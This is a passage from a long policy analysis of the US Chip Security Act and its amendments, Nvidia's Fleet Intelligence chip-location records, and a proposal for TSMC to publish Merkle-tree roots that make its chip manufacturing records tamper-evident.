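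Employing ten people at that rate for five years costs exactly $12 million, so the estimate includes no money for building or securing a database. The listed tasks don't include keeping the record either, presumably because the bill doesn't require it. The registry CNAS proposed in 2023, together with a programme of inspections by BIS, would have cost almost as much in a single year. If Commerce decided to start the record, it would have to pay for it from its ordinary budget or ask Congress for more money, and it could easily leave out a second set of servers or an outside audit.

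The budget office also noted that the committee had widened the duty to supply information. In 2025 the duty applied only to licence holders, but it would now also apply to companies that need no licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. The budget office expects these companies to have the information already, and estimates that the duty would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a major private-sector mandate. This estimate excludes the cost of the security mechanisms, which are legally conditions of an export licence, not mandates.

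### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga filed another version on 28 June 2026 as a proposed addition to the House's new defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the earlier texts, but it still says that Commerce "may" keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end-user.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft, July 2025 | Committee, March 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
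|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed to impose checks | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| What a check must show | Location | Location | No illegal diversion to a destination of concern | No illegal diversion to a destination of concern |
| Reports of failed checks or tampering | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Record of location and end-user | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
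| Who may have to supply data for it | Licence holders | Licence holders | Companies with and without licences | Anyone from designer to distributor |

The committee's text required Commerce to write a rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks, but under the June text the rule "may include" one. Commerce could therefore choose to have neither the reports nor the record. The checks would still take place, but the companies could keep the results to themselves.

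The wider duty to supply data could make the record easier to check. Commerce may request data from almost any company that handles a chip on its way abroad, from the designer to the firm that guards it. Nvidia might report that it sold chip 5307 to a distributor, the distributor that it delivered the chip to Johor, and a security contractor that it is guarding the chip there. If each kept a copy of its report, a BIS employee who rewrote the entry would contradict three companies, where under the original bill there might have been only one. But none of the three could compare its copy with the entry, because the amendment gives them no right to see it. They also wouldn't get a receipt for their data. A company accused of withholding data might have to prove that it had sent them, because the amendment treats a violation of the section as a violation of export-control law.

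Congress would have better access to the record than the public. The amendment applies the confidentiality and procedural rules of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control law. Those rules keep most licensing information from the public but do not let Commerce withhold it from Congress. A congressional committee could request the whole record, request it again a year later, and look for entries that had changed without explanation, though the amendment does not require this. The same rules exempt export-control decisions from the ordinary law on court review, which would make it harder for a company to sue over a wrong entry.

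The amendment does require Commerce to report to Congress in writing on other subjects. Commerce must send three congressional committees a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before waiving the Act's requirements on the grounds that they harm American competitiveness. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice. Commerce must also send the committees several reports on the security mechanisms. Neither the analysis nor the reports have to include the record, the number of entries in it or the number of entries that Commerce has changed.

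Two passages might allow Commerce to add protection later. Before writing the regulations, Commerce must seek public comment on how companies and agencies should "securely" share information. Its later studies may also support research on ways to trace materials and data throughout a product's life. An official could use either passage to propose an append-only record, although the first is about sending information safely and the second is about research.

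The record is also missing from the amendment's timetable. If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, for example, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Final rule and required checks | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
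| First report on better mechanisms | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the better mechanisms | 2 years after the study | 20 December 2030 |
| Record of chips | No deadline | None |

Under the original bill, the first checks would have been due by 18 June 2027.

### Arguments over the bill

The bill's supporters mostly argue from national security. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needs to be confident that the advanced chips it exports will not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The day before the committee met, the advocacy group FDD Action urged members to vote for the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026). Huizenga adds that the bill would spread the best existing security practices and encourage new technology.

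The original bill also suggests that if Commerce can tell where chips are, it can relax its export rules and let more countries buy more chips. That prospect gives honest exporters a reason to want a reliable record, since it depends on Commerce believing the evidence that their chips have stayed where they should.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, its trade group, doubled the time allowed for the first checks. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, but many of the changes address complaints a chipmaker might have. These changes exclude chips not meant for data centres, exempt companies that only manufacture other companies' designs, and rule out any need to change the hardware. They also require Commerce to assess foreign competition every year.

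Some of these assurances are weaker than they look. The June text says that nothing in it may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a kill switch or to meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from doing either. An exporter worried about kill switches would have to rely on Commerce's judgement, or on the waiver.

According to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who leads the House bill with Huizenga, that tracking was technically feasible. The bill doesn't depend on any one technique, since companies could use audits instead if Commerce allowed it.

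Others object to Congress attaching the bill to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants the defence bill passed without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. A measure attached to the defence bill gets less attention than it would alone, so a vague clause is more likely to survive. The usual reply is that the defence bill is one of the few that Congress passes every year, and that smuggling would continue while a separate bill waited.

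China has also objected. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes an embassy spokesperson's warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" from three export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act. The warning applies more to the other two bills, which would cut off sales of chips and chipmaking machines, than to the Chip Security Act, which would add checks to exports that the United States already permits.

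Privacy is a harder question for supporters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has said that data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. That is true of the checks, but the record clause would let Commerce require the location and user of every covered chip abroad, whether or not there was a problem. Anyone who stole the record would know which data centres around the world have American AI chips.

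### Should the record be compulsory?

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, is the only person in this debate to directly criticize the record clause. Rehman argues that Commerce should have to keep the record because it would help enforcement now and could later help countries verify a treaty on AI.

An optional record of exported chips is weak evidence even if nobody alters it. If Commerce has no duty to list every chip, a missing entry may mean that someone deleted it, that the exporter never reported the chip, or that Commerce didn't ask for the information. A mandatory record would rule out the last explanation. Auditors could compare the number of entries with the number of chips on export filings and demand a reason for any difference.

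There are also reasons to leave the decision to Commerce. The department will not know what information the checks produce until it has chosen the mechanisms, and if most companies use certifications, it may not get reliable locations for individual chips. A mandatory record full of outdated entries could mislead investigators, and BIS has struggled to keep up with the few hundred inspections in its existing database. Congress could address this by requiring the record from a later date, such as a year after the final rule.

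A compulsory record would not be enough for a treaty, because China would have no reason to accept a list that the US Commerce Department kept by itself and could change without leaving evidence.

Rehman also complains that the bill calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, since a company that knows the date can prepare for the inspectors. Commerce can solve this problem itself, because it writes the rules and the bill doesn't forbid surprise visits.

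### The companion bills

The Chip Security Act is now one of three bills that congressional leaders want to add to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Mast filed in June 2026, would do much the same. It would not create a chip registry, but unlike the Chip Security Act, it would give copies of BIS's documents to others outside the agency.

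BIS would have to send the application and the proposed licence to two congressional committees at least 30 days (60 in summer) before approving a licence to export covered chips to a company from a country of concern. The documents would state the type and quantity of chips, the end-user and the conditions. BIS, both committees and probably the applicant would then have the original figures. If BIS told the committees that a Chinese company would receive 5,000 chips, and its own files later showed 8,000, the committees could detect the change from their copy.

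The purpose is to give Congress time to block the sale, and protection against altered files is a side effect. That protection covers few of the chips that smugglers are likely to divert. A licence shows what BIS approved on one date, not where each chip is now, and a sale to a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent would not go to the committees. The amendment also exempts approved US companies from some licence requirements when they keep control of their own chips abroad. BIS would then have no application to copy, though the companies would face an annual audit or attestation.

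The third bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, deals more with the equipment and software for making advanced chips than with the chips themselves (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). It would restrict sales and servicing of machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

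Congress dropped an earlier export-control bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the final 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support. John Moolenaar of Michigan had proposed the act in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to put American buyers, including small businesses and universities, in the best position to get AI chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who championed the measure in the Senate, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

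### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the new defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). A week earlier, journalists had reported that the Senate's version would include all three export-control bills. The two chambers then had to agree on one text.

Faisal reports that the three bills needed one last approval to join the package, from Tim Scott. Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chairs the Senate Banking Committee, where Cotton's bill had been waiting since May 2025. He signalled support for the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

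That morning, Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills and wants the government to be able to tell which country each exported chip goes to.

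Senators also had questions for the Commerce Department, which would keep the record. Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Nobody has accused Commerce of altering records. But if senators later use the record to judge how well Commerce enforced the law, Commerce will have an interest in what the record shows and will hold the only complete copy.

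On 4 December, Faisal wrote, citing Bloomberg, that congressional leaders might release the combined text within days. Faisal does not mention the record of exported chips but expects the Chip Security Act to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which matches the mechanisms in the June amendment.

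## Nvidia and other companies as keepers of location data

Congress is debating whether the Commerce Department should record where exported chips are, and Nvidia already keeps such a record for some of its customers. Its Fleet Intelligence service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The service began as an optional tool for managing data centres, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

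### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia first described the service in December 2025. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent monitors the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings or switch the GPU off. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects.

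The announcement presented the service as a way to keep data centres running efficiently. But that month Nvidia also confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). An earlier version of the report, which The Standard published under the same title, cites unnamed sources who said the software would use time delays, as landmark servers do.

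Tom's Hardware pointed out that an opt-in tool might do little against smugglers, who could simply not install it. The new requirement partly addresses this objection, but it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Since the agent can't stop a chip from working, Nvidia would have to enforce the requirement another way, such as by refusing to sell more chips to a company that removed the agent.

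Some customers may want the service anyway. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that in November 2026 BIS issued rules requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the partner would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped it get approval.

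### Five questions for Nvidia's record

The agent, which runs on a server that the customer controls, writes most of each entry. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, an entry describes one server and can include its GPUs' serial numbers, its public internet address, and its country, city and coordinates. Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the customer also gives the agent a name for the site, so a customer could label a site in Shenzhen as "Johor".

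The coordinates are harder to fake, but how much harder depends on how Nvidia calculates them. If Nvidia relies only on the internet address, a customer in Shenzhen could send its traffic through a computer in Malaysia to appear to be there. If Nvidia also measures delays, the detour would slow the replies, which might expose it. The report has no field for a delay, so an auditor could not repeat the calculation. It also lists only one location per server, so a server that moved from Johor to Shenzhen would appear in only one of those cities.

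Nvidia holds the main copy of the record. The customer can download a report for any period and pass it to BIS or another auditor. If Nvidia, the customer and the auditor all keep their copies, more parties hold the record than the Chip Security Act requires. However, the customer chooses which sites and servers each report covers, and BIS may not know if a site or server is missing.

Nvidia protects the reports by signing them on request with its private key. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the signature covers the whole file and the time when Nvidia generated it. Anyone checking the signature could detect a change made by someone without the key, but not one made by Nvidia, which could sign the altered file again.

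| Change | Who could expose it |
|---|---|
| The customer or BIS edits a signed report | Anyone with Nvidia's public key |
| The customer leaves a site out of a report | Nvidia, or an auditor with Nvidia's sales figures |
| The customer removes a server from the service | Anyone who reads a full report for the same period, until the data expire |
| Nvidia alters an old entry and signs a new report | Anyone who kept the earlier report |
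| Nvidia alters an entry before anyone downloads a report | Probably nobody outside Nvidia |

Suppose the report for March places chip 5307 in Shenzhen. In June, someone at Nvidia changes the location to Johor and signs a new report for March. Both signatures are valid, and a reader who sees only the second report has no reason to doubt it. The new report has a later generation time, but Nvidia supplies that time and could backdate it.

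An append-only log would make this kind of change easier to catch, and Nvidia already uses software that supports one. Nvidia signs reports in the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Sigstore's checking tool, cosign, normally looks for each signature in a public append-only log. Nvidia doesn't publish its signatures there, so users must turn off that step with an option called "insecure-ignore-tlog". Nvidia calls the name misleading and says the check is still sound "for our threat model". The check does protect against a customer who edits a report, but not against someone inside Nvidia or a thief with Nvidia's key.

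If Nvidia published its signatures, the log would need to contain only each report's hash and a note of which servers and dates the report covered, so customers' locations would stay private. Nvidia designed the service to regenerate an old report byte for byte, so an unaltered second copy would have the same hash as the first. A different hash would be a reason to investigate.

A log would also help if someone stole the signing key. Nvidia currently plans to replace the key, publish only the new public key and ask customers to download their reports again. An auditor whose old copy then fails the signature check should ask the customer for a fresh one before concluding that the old one is a forgery. But the customer may be the company under investigation, and the old copy may be the only evidence that the record has changed. An auditor who kept the old public key could still check the old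 copy, but without a log, nobody outside Nvidia could tell whether Nvidia or the thief had signed it.

When a customer deletes a server from the service, Nvidia's system only marks it as removed and adds the date. If the customer enrols the server again, the system keeps the original enrolment date. This is a sensible protection against quiet deletions, but it is weakened because customers also decide how long the service keeps their data. The default is 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Settings*. The Commerce Department's inspector general found dozens of BIS inspections that had been open for longer than that, so the evidence could expire before BIS finished an inspection.

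Outsiders can check a report only if the customer gives them a copy. Errors are also hard to trace from the reports alone, which have no field for corrections. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* mention a bug, since fixed, that listed duplicate serial numbers for one type of GPU. An auditor comparing reports from before and after the fix might see serial numbers change without explanation.

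### Nvidia's list of genuine chips

Fleet Intelligence also checks that each GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, a process called attestation. Nvidia acts as a certificate authority for its own chips, issuing certificates that link each chip's device key to Nvidia's root key. Nvidia's post announcing the service's general release describes a check that runs daily or on demand. The check, together with the fields in the inventory report, works roughly as follows.

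1. The agent asks the GPU for evidence and supplies a random number, as a landmark server does.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the measurements with its device key.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements and the chip's certificates to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service checks the signature, confirms that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, and looks up whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
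5. It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware.
6. It returns a pass or a fail, which Fleet Intelligence adds to the server's entry.

Nvidia supplies the certificates, the reference values and the verdict. It also runs a public website, Device Identity Services, where others can fetch certificates to do some of the checking themselves. But they would still depend on Nvidia to say which keys are genuine.

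Any location check that uses device keys has the same weakness. In the earlier example, a landmark server in Osaka timed the replies of chip 2218, which its owner claimed was in Tokyo. Suppose an employee of the chipmaker certifies a second key for chip 2218, and a smuggler loads the key onto an ordinary computer in Tokyo. The computer would pass the check while the real chip ran in Shanghai. An independent organisation running the landmark could not prevent this, because it would have to accept any key the chipmaker had certified.

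If the chipmaker revoked a genuine certificate, the chip's owner would notice but would need the chipmaker's help to fix it. Probably nobody outside the company would notice a false certificate. BIS could protect itself by keeping its own list of chips' public keys, collected at export. Or chipmakers could publish device certificates in an append-only log, as certificate authorities do for websites, so that a second certificate for chip 2218 would be visible. Chipmakers might object that such a log would reveal how many chips they make.

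Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor older chips, including the H100, but their entries depend on whatever the agent reports.

### The dispute over feasibility

Until recently the chip industry argued that compulsory tracking might not be possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

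Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review. He said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that when technical safeguards came up, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises the magazine's report of 12 November 2026.

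Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations, but his account fits the other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already work on H100 chips. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Google already tracked its own AI chips in its data centres for security. Nvidia announced its new requirement eighteen days after Foster's interview appeared. Bloomberg's reporters called this a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

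The objection that the technology is untested is harder to dismiss. Trade associations want proof that it works on a global scale before Congress requires it. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that could provide the proof. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, has now run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but its users volunteered and had little reason to falsify the data. Its use is good evidence that Nvidia can collect the data, but does little to show that data from a smuggler would be accurate.

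Foster plans to go further in 2027, with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America. A chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. If Nvidia did the verifying, it would control which chips could run as well as the record of where they were.

### The seller as custodian

Nvidia has a commercial interest in what its record shows. If the record revealed widespread smuggling, Congress might tighten the export rules and Nvidia might lose customers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China, according to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee. He has since conceded that smugglers do get chips into China. Huang may well have believed his first statement, but a company that could lose customers by finding diverted chips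 has less reason to look for them, and BIS would depend on Nvidia's data.

Nvidia and the Commerce Department, the likely custodians, are both under scrutiny. Lawmakers are asking about reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips reached China, and Martin writes that Nvidia's board reportedly forced Huang to resign in November 2026 before reinstating him 11 days later. Huang responded that protecting national security is a core priority for Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces a possible subpoena. The allegations about Nvidia are unproven, but if either Nvidia or Commerce held the only record of exported chips, investigators would have to rely on evidence from the organisation they were investigating.

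Foreign buyers have a different reason for distrust, which is the fear of back doors. In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its H20 chips, designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors for the United States. Nvidia denied that they did, The Decoder reports, and software experts told Reuters that location checks need not make a chip less secure. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it repeated that its GPUs have no back doors, kill switches or hardware tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, in a related argument against the Chip Security Act, warns that rushing unproven security features into law "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

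The Chinese regulator was asking about the chips rather than Nvidia's records, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how buyers would see Fleet Intelligence. A cloud company in Malaysia can read the agent's code to see what leaves its servers, but it cannot see what Nvidia does with the data afterwards or whether BIS gets the same version of the record. A cautious customer could download a signed report every month. If Nvidia later told BIS that the customer's chips had been in Shenzhen in March, the customer could produce a report with Nvidia's signature that placed them in Johor that month.

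### Firms that check locations for a living

In June 2026 several companies that specialise in location checks signed a letter supporting the Chip Security Act. One of them was GeoComply, whose clients include Amazon. It said that better location verification would be a straightforward win for American security and industry, according to NBC News's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The bill would also create a market for these companies' services, so they are not impartial about whether the checks would work, though they may still be right.

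The independence of other companies as keepers of location data would depend on who hired them. A firm working for the chips' owner would have the same conflict of interest as a private auditor. A firm working for Nvidia could catch a dishonest owner but would have little reason to contradict Nvidia. A firm hired by BIS would be independent of the industry but not of BIS.

A contract could solve much of this problem by requiring the firm to keep every result for a fixed period, including failed checks, and forbidding it to delete any at a client's request. It could also let the owner, BIS and congressional committees each ask for proof of what the firm had recorded. The firm would then be a real second custodian as well as a paid contractor, but it would still need Nvidia to tell it which device keys were genuine.

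## A proposal to fingerprint TSMC's manufacturing records

Nvidia designs and sells its chips, but TSMC makes them. The Taiwanese company manufactures almost all advanced processors and very probably has its own record of every AI chip it has made. Naci Cankaya proposes that TSMC build a Merkle tree over this record now and publish only the root hash. TSMC could then prove years later that nobody had altered a chip's entry, without revealing the rest of the record. Unlike the other proposals for tracking chips, this one starts from the risk of tampering, but it leaves out several of the checks that make append-only logs work.

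### What Cankaya proposes

Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and works on verifying international agreements, according to MIRI's *Naci Cankaya*. One of the proposal's two reasons for protecting TSMC's record is that smugglers might bribe someone to change it. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of its newest manufacturing process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC's screens. Cankaya argues that insiders who can do this might also be able to edit production records, and that access controls, audit logs and backups would not stop a determined insider with a government's support. The case is indirect evidence, since the suspects were accused of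 copying information, not altering it.

The other reason is the fear of secret AI data centres. Governments can't tell how many chips are missing unless they know how many exist, and the United States and China may not believe each other's figures. Cankaya thinks TSMC could supply a "golden record" that doesn't depend on trusting either government. But China might not see TSMC as neutral, because the company has a factory in Arizona and, according to its annual report for 2025, cooperates with requests for documents from the US and Taiwanese authorities.

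TSMC would hash its existing records into a Merkle tree and publish the root. Whenever it added a batch of new chips, it would publish the new root but not the size of the batch. The entries would stay private, though TSMC could later show some to inspectors with security clearance. Cankaya wants TSMC to start soon because a root is more convincing if it was published before the dispute it helps to settle.

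### The identifier inside a chip

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. The proposal relies on a number inside each die, the electronic chip identifier (ECID). A basic ECID records where the die was on its wafer, so that a company can trace a faulty chip back to its origin (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017). The industry standard IEEE 1149.1-2013 sets a general format for ECIDs.

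Ryhel (2022) lists the parts of one such identifier in open-source code for older Nvidia Tegra processors. It has 64 bits: 4 for the chip model, 4 for the vendor, 6 for the factory, 26 for the lot (a group of wafers made together), 6 for the wafer, and 9 each for the die's column and row. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may use a different format.

According to Cankaya, the factory writes the number by blowing microscopic fuses when it tests the wafer, before the die is packaged. Each blown fuse turns a 0 into a 1 and cannot be restored, so a smuggler could turn 1010 into 1011, 1110 or 1111, but not into 0110. To write a number of their choice, the smuggler would have to remove the packaging and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, and a laboratory could look for signs of this.

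An inspector can read the number without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, if the manufacturer has left them accessible. Software may be able to read it too. On Nvidia's computers for cars, a program can fetch a hashed form of the ECID, according to Nvidia's *System ECID Information*. Using software is more convenient, but the result is easier to fake, because a smuggler who controls the computer could make it return another chip's number. If the inspector gets only a hash, TSMC must know how Nvidia calculated it to find the matching entry.

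### Does TSMC have such an archive?

Cankaya infers that the archive exists, since TSMC would need one to trace defects. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* supports this inference, explaining that the company can trace each die to its position on the wafer. TSMC also marks each package with its own barcode, which links to a "product resume" containing the chip's process history, materials and yield data.

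The description doesn't specify how long TSMC keeps these records or whether they cover every chip. Another packaging company, Amkor, offers a similar service, described in its *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Customers* (2019). According to the version of that article in Manufacturing Technology Insights, Amkor keeps the data for at least 15 years for car makers but only five years for commercial customers. If TSMC kept its records of AI chips for five years, it could start deleting those of the first H100s in 2027. A published root can only be used to check records that still exist, so TSMC would also have to promise to keep the archive.

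It is also unclear who writes the identifiers into Nvidia's chips. Texas Instruments writes its own when it first tests each device, according to its *Die-ID Registers*. If Nvidia or a contractor writes Nvidia's, the list of identifiers might be in their files instead of TSMC's. TSMC could probably reconstruct most of the list, since it knows the lot, wafer and position of every die.

### An inspector finds a chip

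Suppose TSMC makes four chips in January 2027, each with a three-digit identifier whose digits give its wafer, column and row. TSMC adds a secret random number to each entry, for reasons explained below. Cankaya's post does not mention this step. We can reuse the toy hash from the earlier example of a registry of owners, with the random number in place of the owner. The hash of an entry is then the last three digits of 371 × identifier + 593 × random number.

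| Identifier | Random number | Hash of entry |
|---|---|---|
| 346 | 82 | 992 |
| 347 | 15 | 632 |
| 348 | 67 | 839 |
| 349 | 41 | 792 |

The hash of a pair is again the last three digits of 31 × left + 17 × right. This gives 496 for the first two chips, 473 for the last two and 417 for the root. TSMC publishes only the root, 417.

In 2031 an inspector finds a GPU in an undeclared data centre and reads its identifier, 348. TSMC reveals the random number 67 and two hashes, 792 and 496. The inspector calculates 839 from the identifier and the random number, combines it with 792 to get 473, and combines 496 with 473 to get 417. This matches the root TSMC published in 2027, so the entry existed then and nobody has changed it since.

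The proof doesn't show who owns the chip, where it has been or how it got to the data centre. It may not even show who bought the chip first, because it protects only what the entry contains, and Cankaya describes the tree's entries only as pointing to chip identifiers. If the entries contain nothing else, an insider could change the customer's name elsewhere in TSMC's database without affecting the root. Each entry would have to include the customer and the delivery date to protect the evidence that smugglers would most want to alter.

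A case from 2024 shows how this could help. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei product and found a chip made by TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TechInsights told TSMC, and TSMC told the US Commerce Department, according to The Japan Times (2024). The chip closely resembled one that TSMC had made for a Chinese company called Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports. If investigators had been able to read the chip's identifier, they could have used TSMC's archive to trace the lot to the order instead of relying on a resemblance. If TSMC had already published a root, it could also have proved that it had not edited the entry after the discovery. But the entry would have named the company that placed the order, not Huawei.

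Cankaya suggests that later handovers could be traced with a method Zhang and Guin published in 2019, in which each company that handles a chip signs its identifier along with a record of the handover. A smuggler could choose not to sign, but the last signature would show who had the chip before it disappeared.

### Chips missing from the archive

TSMC might also have made chips it never recorded. Cankaya calls this "a somewhat contrived threat model", because someone would have had to plan secret production before governments had much reason to want it, and pressure TSMC into it without any employee revealing it. This argument is fair for chips made before the first root but weaker for later ones, since a government that knew about the roots would know to keep its chips out of the tree.

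An independent count would help, such as the factory count that Shavit proposes, perhaps with continuous video of key machines. Inspectors could compare this count with the number of entries, but only if TSMC gave them the batch sizes that Cankaya would keep secret. The archive would also exclude AI chips from other manufacturers, though that gap is small today. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, TSMC does almost all advanced production, and no alternative to its advanced packaging exists at a comparable scale.

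The tree could be less useful if TSMC refused to cooperate. If TSMC told the inspector that it had no entry for chip 348, the inspector could not tell whether that was true or TSMC was withholding the proof that the entry existed. TSMC could avoid this ambiguity by sorting the entries in each batch by chip identifier. To show that a chip had no entry, it would prove that the two entries the chip would fall between were next to each other in the tree.

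### Why each entry needs a random number

Cankaya expects the published root to reveal nothing sensitive. This is true for a large batch, because an outsider would have to guess every entry at once. But whenever TSMC proves that a chip is in the tree, it also reveals the hash of the neighbouring entry.

Without random numbers, the hash of chip 349 would be 479, the last three digits of 371 × 349. The inspector who asked about chip 348 would receive 479 as part of the proof, and could try nearby identifiers until one gave the same result. With a random number included, the hash is 792, which any identifier could produce with the right random number.

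Real identifiers are longer but still easy to guess because they follow a pattern. In the Tegra format, the lot code has five characters, each a digit or a letter. For a known model, vendor and factory, there are 36^5 possible lot codes and 2^24 combinations of wafer, column and row, which makes about 10^15 possible identifiers. A high-end graphics card that computed ten billion hashes a second could try them all in 28 hours.

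Including the customer's name would make this leak more serious. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers. Someone who knew the identifier of the neighbouring chip would need at most 6.8 million guesses to find its product and customer, which would take an ordinary computer a few seconds.

Adding a secret 32-byte random number to each entry would make guessing hopeless. Each chip needs its own number, because if they all shared one, TSMC would expose every entry to guessing once it revealed the number to prove the first. TSMC would also have to store the numbers as carefully as the records, since it can't prove an entry whose number it has lost. It could calculate them all from one secret key, which is easier to back up, but anyone who stole the key could start guessing again.

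### Are published roots enough?

In February 2027 TSMC adds a fifth chip, whose entry has the hash 640, and the root changes from 417 to 807. If an insider also replaced the entry for chip 348 with one for a non-existent chip 351, keeping the same random number, the new root would be 888. Outsiders couldn't tell from the new root whether an old entry had been replaced, because they would expect any new batch to change the root.

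The old root still gives some protection, because an inspector who kept it (417) and asked about chip 348 would not get a valid proof. But it might be years before anyone asked about that chip, if anyone ever did. A consistency proof would expose the change at once. For a billion chips, the proof would contain at most 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

Cankaya's post doesn't mention consistency proofs. They would make it harder to hide batch sizes, because a reader checking a standard consistency proof has to know how many entries each version of the tree contains. TSMC could hide its output by padding each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries, whose hashes readers couldn't tell apart from those of real entries. Or it could give the proofs only to witnesses who agreed to keep the sizes secret.

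Even with consistency proofs, TSMC could cheat without outsiders noticing by adding two entries for chip 348 to the same batch, one naming customer A and the other customer B. Years later, it could prove whichever entry suited it and never mention the other. Someone other than TSMC would have to read every entry to rule this out. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral third-party verifiers for chip manufacturing in general, and such a verifier could read each batch in confidence, reject duplicates and check that the dummy entries did not represent real chips.

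A root protects an entry only after TSMC publishes the root, so with monthly batches an insider could have up to a month to make undetectable changes.

Cankaya doesn't suggest who should keep the roots. If they appeared only on TSMC's website, an insider might replace an old one. A root is 64 characters long in the usual notation, so TSMC could print it in the annual report it already sends to shareholders. Commerce, Taiwan's government, a Chinese institution and large customers such as Nvidia could also keep copies at almost no cost. Replacing a root in every copy would be harder if more of these holders had reason to distrust one another.

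### The comparison with Certificate Transparency

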